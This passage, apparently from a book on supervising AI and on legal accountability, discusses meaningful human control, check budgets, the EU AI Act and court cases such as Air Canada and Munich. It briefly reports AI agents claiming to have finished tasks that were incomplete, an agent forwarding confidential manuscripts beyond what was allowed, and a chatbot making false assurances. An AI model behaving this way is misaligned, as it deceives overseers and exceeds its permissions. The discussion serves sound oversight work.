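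Compensation has moved faster, and by 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 people had received over £1.7 billion in total, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In October the government announced an independent investigation into the software that branches had used before Horizon. Some branches used one such program, Capture, from 1992, and the consultancy Kroll reported in 2024 that it was probably faulty too.

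## What good supervision requires

The subpostmasters could see that Horizon's totals were wrong, but they had no power to stop the software or make anyone investigate it. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were free to reject any suggestion but often did not notice which ones were wrong. Neither group could supervise the machine properly, because supervision requires both control and knowledge, which a person must also have to be blameworthy.

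Good supervision requires an organisation to do more than name a supervisor. Somebody also has to choose a system that a person can check, give the supervisor time to check it, and act on what she finds. Much of this work happens before the system runs or after it has finished, and the supervisor cannot do all of it herself.

### Five functions of a supervisor

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied people who supervise a machine that runs a process they used to run themselves. As Baum and colleagues summarise his account, a supervisor has five functions: she plans the task, teaches the machine the plan, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. At the letting agency, planning means deciding that the program should rank applicants by whether they can pay the rent, and teaching means writing instructions to match. The branch manager monitors the program by comparing its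 rankings with the applicants' forms, and she intervenes by holding back a refusal that looks wrong. If she learns that the program undervalues self-employed people, she has the instructions changed.

Baum and colleagues conclude that effective supervision depends mainly on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards, although most people think of it as monitoring and intervening. Monitoring is hard to keep up, and watching every step would use up the time the machine was supposed to save. The evidence on tired and trusting supervisors supports this conclusion, because better instructions can prevent errors that such supervisors might miss.

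Sheridan's list describes the supervisor's work but not whether it is worth doing. A negotiator could perform all five functions well by planning to exclude parents, teaching the program to do it, watching for any who slipped through, removing them and improving her instructions. An ethic of supervision also has to specify which reasons the machine should respond to.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons, where it has wide support but no agreed meaning, as Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made it more precise by proposing two conditions, tracking and tracing.

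A system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change its behavior. Suppose the agency should put an applicant low on the list only if she is unlikely to pay the rent. If the program ranks her low because her income is too small, it would rank her higher if she earned more. If it would keep her near the bottom whatever she earned, because she has children, it is tracking something else. One can test for this by changing one fact at a time, as Chupilkin did when he varied race and education and kept income the same.

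Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Giulio Mecacci later distinguished reasons close to an action from those further away, and Baum and colleagues adopt the distinction. Mecacci's example is a self-driving car, which may respond perfectly to every reason to brake or change lanes and still fail to serve its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Likewise, a program could read each tenancy form correctly and still defeat the agency's aim of treating families fairly.

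It also matters which reasons the system tracks. On the original account, a program that faithfully excludes parents can be under the negotiator's meaningful control, because control does not guarantee good aims. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp holds instead that meaningful control requires the system to track reasons that really count in favour of an action, whether or not they move the user. The negotiator is to blame on either view, but the original account needs a separate requirement that the purpose be justified. Keeping control and justification separate is clearer, because we can then say that the negotiator had full control and used it badly.

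Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and is in a position to be responsible for it. This requirement isn't met if one person has the knowledge and another has the sense of responsibility. Suppose the developer's engineers know that the program confuses applicants with the same surname, but assume that checking is the agency's responsibility. The manager accepts that responsibility, but believes that the program never confuses people. A page of warnings from the developer could fix this, provided that somebody makes sure the manager reads it.

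Neither condition requires a person to watch the system all the time. An agency can sometimes improve control more by narrowing the task. For example, a program that only extracts incomes and dates from the forms doesn't have to track the subtler reasons for choosing one tenant over another.

### Before the system runs

The first duty is to have a justified purpose. An agency that wants a fast and fair way to find tenants who can pay has one, but an agency that wants a pretext for excluding benefit claimants does not, and no amount of checking will supply it. The purpose must also suit a machine. Green suggests that government bodies should consider how much individual discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

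- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can mostly decide, and too much human involvement may make the results worse.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

The letting agency makes decisions of both kinds. Comparing an income with the rent takes little discretion, but deciding whether an eviction six years ago should still count against someone takes a lot.

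Next, somebody has to test the system for the task. Green points out that testing the algorithm alone is not enough if a person will be working with it. He proposes testing the two together in a laboratory, first with ordinary people, because this is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use it. A letting agency could run a small version in an afternoon by taking sixty old applications, planting ten mistakes in the program's summaries and counting how many the manager finds. If she finds only three, the agency learns that she misses most of the mistakes before any applicant is harmed.

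Such a test can also compare ways of working. Green cites evidence that people use an algorithm better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues improved whether they saw the suggestion before or after making their own decision, so an agency should test which order works better for its own staff.

The supervisor must be competent, meaning she could do the task herself and knows how the system tends to fail. Green reports that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, so a training certificate is weak evidence that she will catch errors. He also describes an irony the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in the 1980s, that organisations often adopt a machine because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it. Green infers that judging an algorithm's prediction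 is harder than making one's own. This is true of the ranking but not of single facts, so an agency can make supervision easier by having the program produce claims the manager can look up, such as an income with the page it came from, instead of a score out of 100.

Finally, the agency should limit what the program can see and do. For example, it may not see applicants' nationality, telephone former landlords or send refusals. The manager has to know these limits to notice when the program crosses one.

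### How much to check

Checks should be in proportion to the stakes. In an invented example, a chain of letting agencies uses its program to produce 400 outputs a day, including summaries, replies and refusals, and 3 percent of them, or 12 a day, are wrong. A half-minute check finds 50 percent of the errors and a three-minute check finds 90 percent.

| Way of checking (invented figures) | Time per day | Errors left |
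|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | 12 |
| Half a minute on every output | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 |
| Three minutes on every output | 20 hours | 1.2 |
| Three minutes on 40 risky outputs, half a minute on the other 360 | 5 hours | 3.6 |

The last row assumes that the chain can identify 40 outputs that contain half of the errors. These might be the refusals and the forms with common surnames. Checking them thoroughly takes two hours and leaves 0.6 errors. Quick checks on the other 360 take three hours and leave three errors.

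Selective checking takes an hour and forty minutes longer than quick checks alone and catches 2.4 more errors a day. The extra catch depends on knowing where the errors are. If the chain picked the 40 outputs at random, they would contain only 1.2 errors on average, and the same five hours of work would leave about 5.5 errors uncaught.

The table counts all errors equally, but a wrong refusal can leave a family without a flat, while a clumsy reply only means that somebody has to send a second email. The chain should therefore check an output thoroughly if a mistake in it would do serious harm, even if such mistakes are rare. The example also assumes that the supervisor works as well in the fifth hour as in the first and never "corrects" an output that was right, so real checking would probably leave more errors.

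An employer largely determines how many errors get through by setting how long the supervisor has. If she has one hour, about eight of the 12 errors will remain even if she divides her time as well as possible. She is not to blame for those eight, and whoever gave her one hour has either accepted them or should have found out about them. Clearer instructions that prevented half of the errors would leave six before any checking, and the quick checks would take more than three hours to do as well.

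Even 3.6 errors a day add up to 18 in a five-day week. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do, how easily the people affected can get them corrected, and how many errors the staff made before they had the program. If the chain cannot afford enough checks to make the remaining errors acceptable, it should not use the program for that task.

### The power to refuse and to stop

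Finding an error does not help if the supervisor cannot act on it. In the drone experiment, participants could always reject every action offered, but they rarely did. Faas and colleagues think this option was probably a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not get the drone out of trouble. They hold that oversight based on pseudo-choices is not effective and should not satisfy the law. The manager would have only a pseudo-choice if her "reject" button sent the form back to the same program, which then produced the same ranking.

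A system may still remove bad options. Faas and colleagues conclude from their results that designers can restrict choices as long as a meaningful decision remains. Two options may not be enough for that, because if one is absurd, the person can only accept the one the system has already selected.

Employers can also make refusing so much work that hardly anyone does it, for instance by requiring a page of reasons for each rejection but only a click for each approval. Asking for reasons can be justified, because people who overrode an algorithm tended to make its results worse in several studies that Green cites. An employer could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

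Some official guidance treats a supervisor's near-constant agreement with the machine as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that an algorithm needing frequent correction should be improved or dropped. How often a supervisor disagrees is also a poor measure of her work. In the invented example, a perfect supervisor would reject only 3 percent of the outputs, and a careless one could reach the same figure by rejecting 12 at random. Occasionally planting a few known errors and checking whether the supervisor finds them would be a better test.

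The manager also needs to be able to stop the system altogether. This requires a fallback, such as enough staff to read the forms by hand for a week. Without one, stopping the system would leave every applicant waiting, and she would be under pressure to keep it running even when she suspected a serious fault.

### Records, correction and reporting

An agency that owes a rejected applicant an explanation needs records of the program's inputs, instructions and outputs, and of any changes the manager made. It should keep these records in a form that people can use. Baum and colleagues reject any system that generates a million justifications that no human can read, even if every one is correct.

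Records also reveal patterns that individual checks miss. The manager could read sixty refusals and find each one defensible, even if a monthly count showed that the program was turning down families twice as often as couples. Green recommends also counting supervisors' interventions, to see whether they override the machine more often for people of one race than another.

When the agency finds an error, it must correct it for the person affected and look for other errors. If the manager discovers in June that the program attributed one man's arrears to another, there may be similar mistakes in the refusals from May. The agency should also tell the developer, because other agencies may be using the same program and only the developer can fix it for all of them.

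The supervisor is responsible for reporting what she finds, and the employer is responsible for investigating it. The subpostmasters reported what they found, but a report protects people only if someone with the power to act is willing to believe it.

### What the employer owes the supervisor

The manager owes her employer and the applicants attention and honesty. She should say if she does not understand the program, and she must not sign that she has checked a refusal when she hasn't. But she cannot make more time, train herself on a system whose faults nobody has told her about, or give herself authority over the regional director. The employer owes her that time, training and authority because it has asked her to answer for the result.

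If the director gives her one hour for checks that take five, she should tell him in writing that this is too little time and mark the remaining outputs as unchecked. If he tells her to sign them anyway, she ought to refuse, even though she may lose her job. If she signs for fear of losing it, she has a partial excuse. The excuse is stronger if the outputs are routine replies than if they are refusals that could leave people homeless, since we can reasonably expect a person to risk more to prevent greater harm.

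Supervision includes protecting staff who refuse, because an employer should not build a safeguard that works only if they are brave. The protection has to cover honest mistakes. If a manager gets into trouble whenever she stops the program without good cause, she will soon wait until she is certain, and by then the program may have sent out the refusals. Someone other than the person with the sales target should decide disputes about whether to restart the program.

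Without such support, the supervisor is mainly useful as someone to blame. Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man, who was Black, after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds that the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the officers. The chief's figure supports this, since he kept the system in use even though he knew it was nearly always wrong. But if the detective also knew the figure, he had an excellent reason to doubt the match, and he can be fully to blame for not doubting it without the chief being any less to blame.

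### Supervising agents over many steps

An AI agent that takes hundreds of small steps is harder to supervise than a program that produces a list. In the example from Baum and colleagues, the agent that declined students' meetings also forwards messages for the research leader. Suppose it sends an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has asked for it, and then answers similar requests. There is a good reason to send each message, but after half a dozen, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would have allowed. If she approved each message, she might as well write them herself, and if she reviewed them at the end of the month, it would be too late to stop the manuscripts from being sent.

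Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight," in which the agent's supervisor writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. This agenda consists of the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. She might write that the agent may never forward unpublished work without asking, that supervising students matters more than speaking to journalists, and that it must consult her before refusing the same student twice.

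The agent then works within this agenda. Afterwards, she compares what it did with what she wrote, notices what she left out, and revises the agenda. She cannot state everything that matters to her in advance, and she may discover some of it only when the agent gets it wrong. Baum and colleagues therefore describe the process as a spiral in which each round starts from a better agenda than the last. They still allow for intervention, because the agenda specifies when the agent must stop and ask.

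This account fits well with tracking. An experienced colleague already knows much of what matters in the organisation, and a manager who delegates to him can ask whether he sees why a task is important. An AI agent may know none of this, and talking to it may not reliably change what it does, so the manager has to state her more distant reasons explicitly.

The process can fail at four points, and the person who has to answer for the failure is not always the same.

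| Failure | What goes wrong | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The research leader leaves out something that her role requires, such as her duty to her students | The research leader |
| Translation | The software cannot turn her agenda into a form that the agent can use | The developer |
| Compliance | The agent has the agenda in usable form but does not act on it | The developer |
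| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The research leader if she did not look; the developer if the records were unreadable |

Distinguishing these failures makes it harder for developers and users to blame each other for every bad result. Translation and compliance failures may be hard to tell apart in practice, since both look like an agent ignoring its instructions. That matters little to the students, because the developer must answer in either case. Distinguishing specification failures from translation failures matters more. If the research leader wrote "be considerate to students" and the agent politely refused their meetings, she and the developer could each say the other was at fault. An agenda with concrete examples and a trial run would help settle who was right.

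Supervisors must also look beyond the agent's account of its work. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that were incomplete. The research leader therefore has to read her sent mail from time to time as well as the agent's weekly summary.

An organisation can write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the records without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal does not prevent this, though they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. An inspector could ask when the agenda last changed and why. If an agent has handled thousands of messages and nobody has ever revised its instructions, then unless the first version was remarkably good, nobody has been checking the agent's work.

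Anticipatory oversight also requires software that can represent reasons that allow for exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and put changes into effect before the next round. Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet these requirements in any substantial sense, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do. This conclusion is severe, but it follows from the principle that nobody should start what they cannot supervise. It is less convincing for an agent that books meeting rooms, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

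This account assumes a single supervisor, but in a letting agency the owners, the manager and the negotiator may all give the program instructions. The agency would have to adapt the account, for example by making one of them responsible for the agenda and requiring the others to give their instructions through her, so that at least one person knows everything the program has been told.

### The oversight duties of the EU AI Act

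The European Union's AI Act divides supervision between the developer and the deployer for systems it classes as high-risk, which can include those that rank job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that a supervisor can understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it safely. These measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy, and the context in which it is used.

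Article 26 requires deployers to assign supervision to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also monitor the system and, if it presents a risk, inform those concerned and suspend its use, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024).

The two articles cover most of the duties before, during and after use. They also divide the duties sensibly between developers and deployers, because a deployer cannot add a stop button to a system built without one, and a developer cannot give a deployer's staff more time. But the sentence about supervisors omits both time and protection for someone who refuses. A court could interpret "support" and "authority" to include both, since a supervisor who would lose her job for stopping the system has little authority over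 it.

Employers may comply only on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies required to show who supervises their systems often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show that the manager is in charge of the program, but not whether she understands it or has ever stopped it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives the standards committee time to specify how developers can comply. Developers and deployers must still take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI.

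The delay affects when authorities can enforce the duties, but an unsupervised ranking can harm job applicants in 2026 just as it can in 2028. An employer already using such a system doesn't need to wait for a technical standard before training its supervisor and letting her stop it.

### Lawyers who use AI

Lawyers had duties of supervision long before language models existed, and their professional bodies have applied these duties to AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in July 2024, says that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate need not always read the rest. Law firm managers must set clear policies on AI use and see that staff receive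 training.

Checking only a sample of a model's output is not enough for some of a lawyer's work. A lawyer should look up every case the model cites, because an invented case can do serious harm by misleading a judge, and each citation takes only a minute or two to look up.

The English High Court took a similar view in June 2025 in *Ayinde*, a ruling on two matters in which lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist. In one, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's own research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were not real. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research, so the solicitor was not excused because his client had done it.

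The court also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to make sure lawyers complied. It did not start contempt proceedings against the barrister, partly because there were unanswered questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. The court recognised that they might have failed in their duty to prepare her, but it still held her to her own duty to check, and it referred both lawyers to their regulators.

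The lawyers' code starts from a lawyer's responsibility for her work, whatever tool she uses, while the AI Act starts from what the system must allow a person to do. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, but the letting agency's manager has no such clear test for whether an applicant belongs in fortieth place. She depends more on the kind of help that Article 14 requires of developers, which the lawyers' rules do not provide.

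### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these documents describe, and that the rules then reassure the public about systems that nobody should be using. Officials can praise an algorithm's precision when they introduce it and blame the person overseeing it when it goes wrong. The Austrian employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it described the algorithm as merely a second opinion.

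Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may never change one.

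The court could answer that a score may influence some sentences without settling any of them, as a character reference does. The distinction is reasonable, but a judge has to be able to keep to it. Green cites experiments in which people who saw risk scores unknowingly gave more weight to risk than they otherwise would have. A judge who sincerely says the score made no difference may therefore be wrong.

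Green's most important point holds even if people supervise well. If the police could check facial recognition perfectly and never arrested the wrong person, critics who think the police should not be able to identify everyone in a crowd would still object. Perfect supervision would make their objection harder to argue, because the authorities could say the system had effective safeguards.

This argument defeats any rule that permits a system merely because a person supervises it, but not an ethic of supervision that begins with the system's purpose. A supervisor can make a system better at serving its purpose, so she has a reason to refuse if that purpose is wrong. Green also wants to keep people in these decisions. He wants public agencies to justify a system in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed supervision works, and then get approval from the public or an elected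 body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Public approval has its own weaknesses. A majority may be happy with a system that mainly burdens a minority. Green's proposal offers some protection, because it would also ban uses that violate basic notions of justice and human rights. Written justifications can become a formality, just as inspection records can. A private letting agency has no council to ask for approval, but it could publish its program's purpose and error rate, and how many planted errors its managers catch, so that tenants' groups and regulators could challenge it.

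The alternative to a supervised program is often a person working alone, who also makes mistakes. A negotiator who has to read sixty forms may be more prejudiced than the program, and Green accepts that some algorithms predict more accurately and fairly than officials do. A fair test therefore compares the supervised program with the negotiator working alone, rather than with a perfect decision. Where nobody has made that comparison, Green is right to put the burden of proof on those who want to introduce the system, because the agency, unlike the applicants, can run the test.

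## How institutions and courts hold people to account

A letting agency can promise to test its ranking program, check its refusals and let the branch manager stop the program. This protects applicants only if the agency faces consequences for breaking the promise. People are accountable when somebody else can make them explain a decision and, if the explanation is not good enough, put things right.

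### What turns a duty into accountability

Suppose a mother of two applies for a flat and a program automatically rejects her. She suspects it marked her down for having children. To challenge the decision effectively, she needs a person to complain to, records of what happened, a body that can demand reasons, and a remedy.

If a person complains about a refusal and reaches only a chatbot, they have nobody to question. The agency therefore has to name someone who answers for refusals and has enough authority to find out what happened.

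The records must show who decided what, as well as what the program received and produced. Somebody chose to buy the program, somebody let it see how many children each applicant had, and somebody may have switched off a check because it slowed the office down. Knowledge at Wharton's *Who's Accountable When AI Fails?* recommends recording who bypassed a safeguard, when and why. Without such a record, each person in the office can sincerely say that someone else made the choice.

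A court, regulator or ombudsman can demand reasons from an unwilling agency. Whichever body does this must be independent of the agency, because an agency that judges complaints against itself has a motive to find that its software worked, as the Post Office did with Horizon. The remedy should also help the applicant. A fine may punish the agency, but she needs someone to reconsider her application, correct her record or compensate her.

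An agency that does no more than name a responsible person has mainly chosen whom to blame. If a manager's name is on every refusal but no record shows that the owners gave her just an hour to check sixty forms, an investigator will see only her signature.

### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, who studies communication and computing at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to find the people behind a harmful output. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), he argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of building and using a machine-learning system. He divides these choices into five layers. The lowest is the objective function, the measure that training makes the system maximise or minimise.

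| Layer | What people choose | In the letting agency's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the system learns to do well | The model's developer rewards it for predicting text |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, design and corrections | The developer picks the texts and the people who rate its answers |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, audience and safeguards | The firm that made the ranking program and the agency decide to use it on tenants |
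| 3. User interaction | Particular instructions | The negotiator asks for "the best tenants" |
| 4. Duty of care | Checking and correcting afterwards | The manager reads the ranking, and the agency responds to complaints |

Hilbert would ask three questions at each layer. Did this party itself make the choice deliberately, and how specific was its intention? Did the choice contribute to the harm, and was that kind of harm foreseeable? What share of the responsibility does the party therefore bear?

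Hilbert uses dice to explain differences in intention. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row caused damage, the maker of the fair die would know that accidents would happen without intending any particular one. A clear warning might then shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer doesn't choose the words a user will see, but it designs the process that makes some words more likely than others, so it must answer for the risks it knew or should have known about.

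This is a useful guide to where an investigator should look. It also applies to the attack on Hugging Face, since Hilbert notes that the people running the test had deliberately switched off safety filters to measure what the agents could do. But his theory relies more on foresight than on intention. A developer that rewards a model for predicting text intends it to predict text, not to refuse families. If the developer is responsible for the refusals, it is because it could have foreseen them and taken precautions. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to one's end, but a wrongful refusal is a side effect of what the developer does rather than a means to its end.

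Hilbert also claims that the chain of human intentions never breaks in present systems, and would break only if a system could replace its own objectives with ones that did not come from human input. He may be right, but an unbroken chain does little to show who is responsible. One could trace a forged cheque back to the teacher who taught the forger to write, but nobody would blame the teacher. Responsibility depends on how much each person could foresee and control, which is why Hilbert's second and third questions are necessary.

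Those questions can be hard to answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks. AIhub is more pessimistic, arguing that lawyers' usual way of finding fault assumes human actors, sequential decisions and traceable causes, and that AI agents violate all three assumptions. This overstates the first point, since people still design, buy and start the agents, but it is a fair warning about evidence. Hilbert concedes that it is hard to prove what each of several companies contributed, or which design choice inside a model with billions of parameters led to a particular answer. He suggests that a supplier should have to show that it took adequate care once its system has caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

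Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a graph showing how the people and AI systems involved affected one another. A court would look at each system's safety features, and would also treat its goals and what it could predict as evidence of what the people behind it intended and could foresee.

### The defence that the machine did it

Companies have sometimes tried to place responsibility on the machine. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

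Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and won in February 2024. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts Air Canada's defence, which the tribunal summarised as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the other page, since he had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another. He received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

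The defence is also bad ethics. A chatbot cannot pay a refund or owe anyone an explanation, so if Air Canada transferred its responsibility to the chatbot, nobody would be responsible. Schneier adds that if companies had to answer for their employees' mistakes but not for those of AI systems, they would have a reason to replace employees with AI whether or not it did the job well.

Under a California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A Californian letting agency could not argue that its program sent the refusals by itself, but it could still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the mix-up of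 surnames.

A company might try to revive the forbidden defence by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous system would do. Under Köhler's distinction between recklessness and accident, that claim excuses the company only if it had good reason to think the system was reliable.

Other companies use the opposite defence, that a human made the decision. The American insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit alleging that a program called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved (Killoran and Park, 2026, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*). According to the suit, UnitedHealth knew that the program was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

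The case is ongoing, so nobody has established which account is true. But even if UnitedHealth's answer were correct, it would still be responsible, because the reviewers were working for it. Other records would then matter, such as those showing how long the reviewers had for each case and how often they disagreed with the program.

### False answers in Munich and Hangzhou

In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" could see an AI-written summary accusing the publisher of cheating its customers. The summary included claims that it lured people into subscriptions and kept changing its name. The publisher said Google had confused it with unrelated companies.

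When the publisher complained, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address the publisher had used and referred it to an online form, according to the judgment (LG München I, 2026). Eight days later, by the publisher's account, a search still produced much the same text. Google asked for further information more than three weeks after the first complaint.

On 28 May 2026, the court issued an interim injunction forbidding Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that the summaries were Google's own content, rejecting Google's argument that a search engine only displays other people's information and so is liable only after someone points out an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's reasons: the summaries use their own wording,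 they contained claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why the court did not extend the usual protection of search engines to the AI summaries. Earlier courts had spared search companies from broad duties to monitor content because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The summaries are not essential in this way, since the links already guide people through the web. The court also rejected the defence that users can check the answer for themselves.

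Google told The Decoder that it designs the summaries to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but this is a weak defence of claims that appear in none of the cited pages. Google has said it will appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). Vetrugno mentions decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that support the same conclusion on other legal grounds, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the question when it hears the appeal from Hamm.

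A Chinese court reached what looks like the opposite result. In June 2025 a man asked an AI app about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The app generated replies insisting that the address was right, promising him ¥100,000 if it was not, and telling him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Neither side appealed.

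According to Mondaq's account of the ruling, the app's promise did not bind the company behind it, because an AI system cannot make a legal declaration or act as the company's representative. The court treated the app as a service rather than a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The company had to keep out clearly illegal content, warn users prominently that answers might be wrong, and take reasonable steps to make answers accurate, but it did not have to guarantee that every answer was correct.

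The two cases differ in their victims as well as in the laws that applied. The man in Hangzhou was using the app, so a warning could help him protect himself. The publisher in Munich had not asked Google anything, and could hardly protect itself by telling strangers to check what they read. A warning to users may therefore excuse a company for misleading a user but not for defaming someone else.

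Moffatt was also a user, but he had better reason to rely on what he read. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's fares, whereas few people would plan their finances around a general chatbot's offer to pay ¥100,000 for a wrong address. The Hangzhou court was right that an AI system has no authority of its own. But a company can lead people to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's by having it answer customer enquiries, and the company should then stand by those statements. Otherwise, as Schneier observes, it could honour them when that is convenient and disown the rest.

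### What follows from calling AI an agent

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr shares Margaryan's worry that talk of AI as an agent hides the people behind it. He adds that those people have their own interests, often corporate ones, and that humanising AI helps them dodge responsibility. He points out that even ordinary terms like "hallucinating" ascribe human qualities to software. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* says this matters in policy because the sentence "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between the program producing an output and a person deciding to use it.

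Both are right about moral agency, but in law, an agent acts on behalf of someone who must answer for what the agent does. Schneier uses the word in this legal sense when he calls AI systems agents of whoever deploys them, which implies that a company that deploys an AI system is responsible for what it does.

Legal responsibility can extend to suppliers too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers. A federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent when its software rejected people. The judge did not find Workday liable, although Hilbert presents the ruling that way. The theory is sensible, because discrimination law should still apply when employers hand the job of rejecting people to another company.

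### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming this person protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They made serious mistakes, which were the subject of much of the public discussion. But the airline and the manufacturer had also helped create a situation in which pilots rarely flew by hand and then had to do so in an emergency.

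The branch manager could end up in the same position if an investigator finds only her signature on a wrongful refusal. But a person is in a moral crumple zone only when she receives more blame than her control and knowledge justify, so an investigator has to establish what she controlled and knew before using the term. The term does not fit the negotiator who orders the program to exclude parents, who is near the machine but deserves the blame.

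### An experiment with mock jurors

Jurors cannot assign fault to an AI system because it is not a legal person, so it is hard to tell whether they would like to blame it and whom they blame when they can't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in an online experiment with 199 American participants. Each read two of four invented cases: a faked kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

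The experiment had three phases. First, participants divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. Finally, participants learned some compensation rules and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed how much money each party would pay or receive.

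In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their cases. They blamed it much more often when its makers had also contributed to the harm. About 40% blamed it for the leaked manuscript, but fewer than 10% blamed it for the weight-loss plan.

Three participants began with exactly the same division in the manuscript case and then parted ways:

| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
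|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

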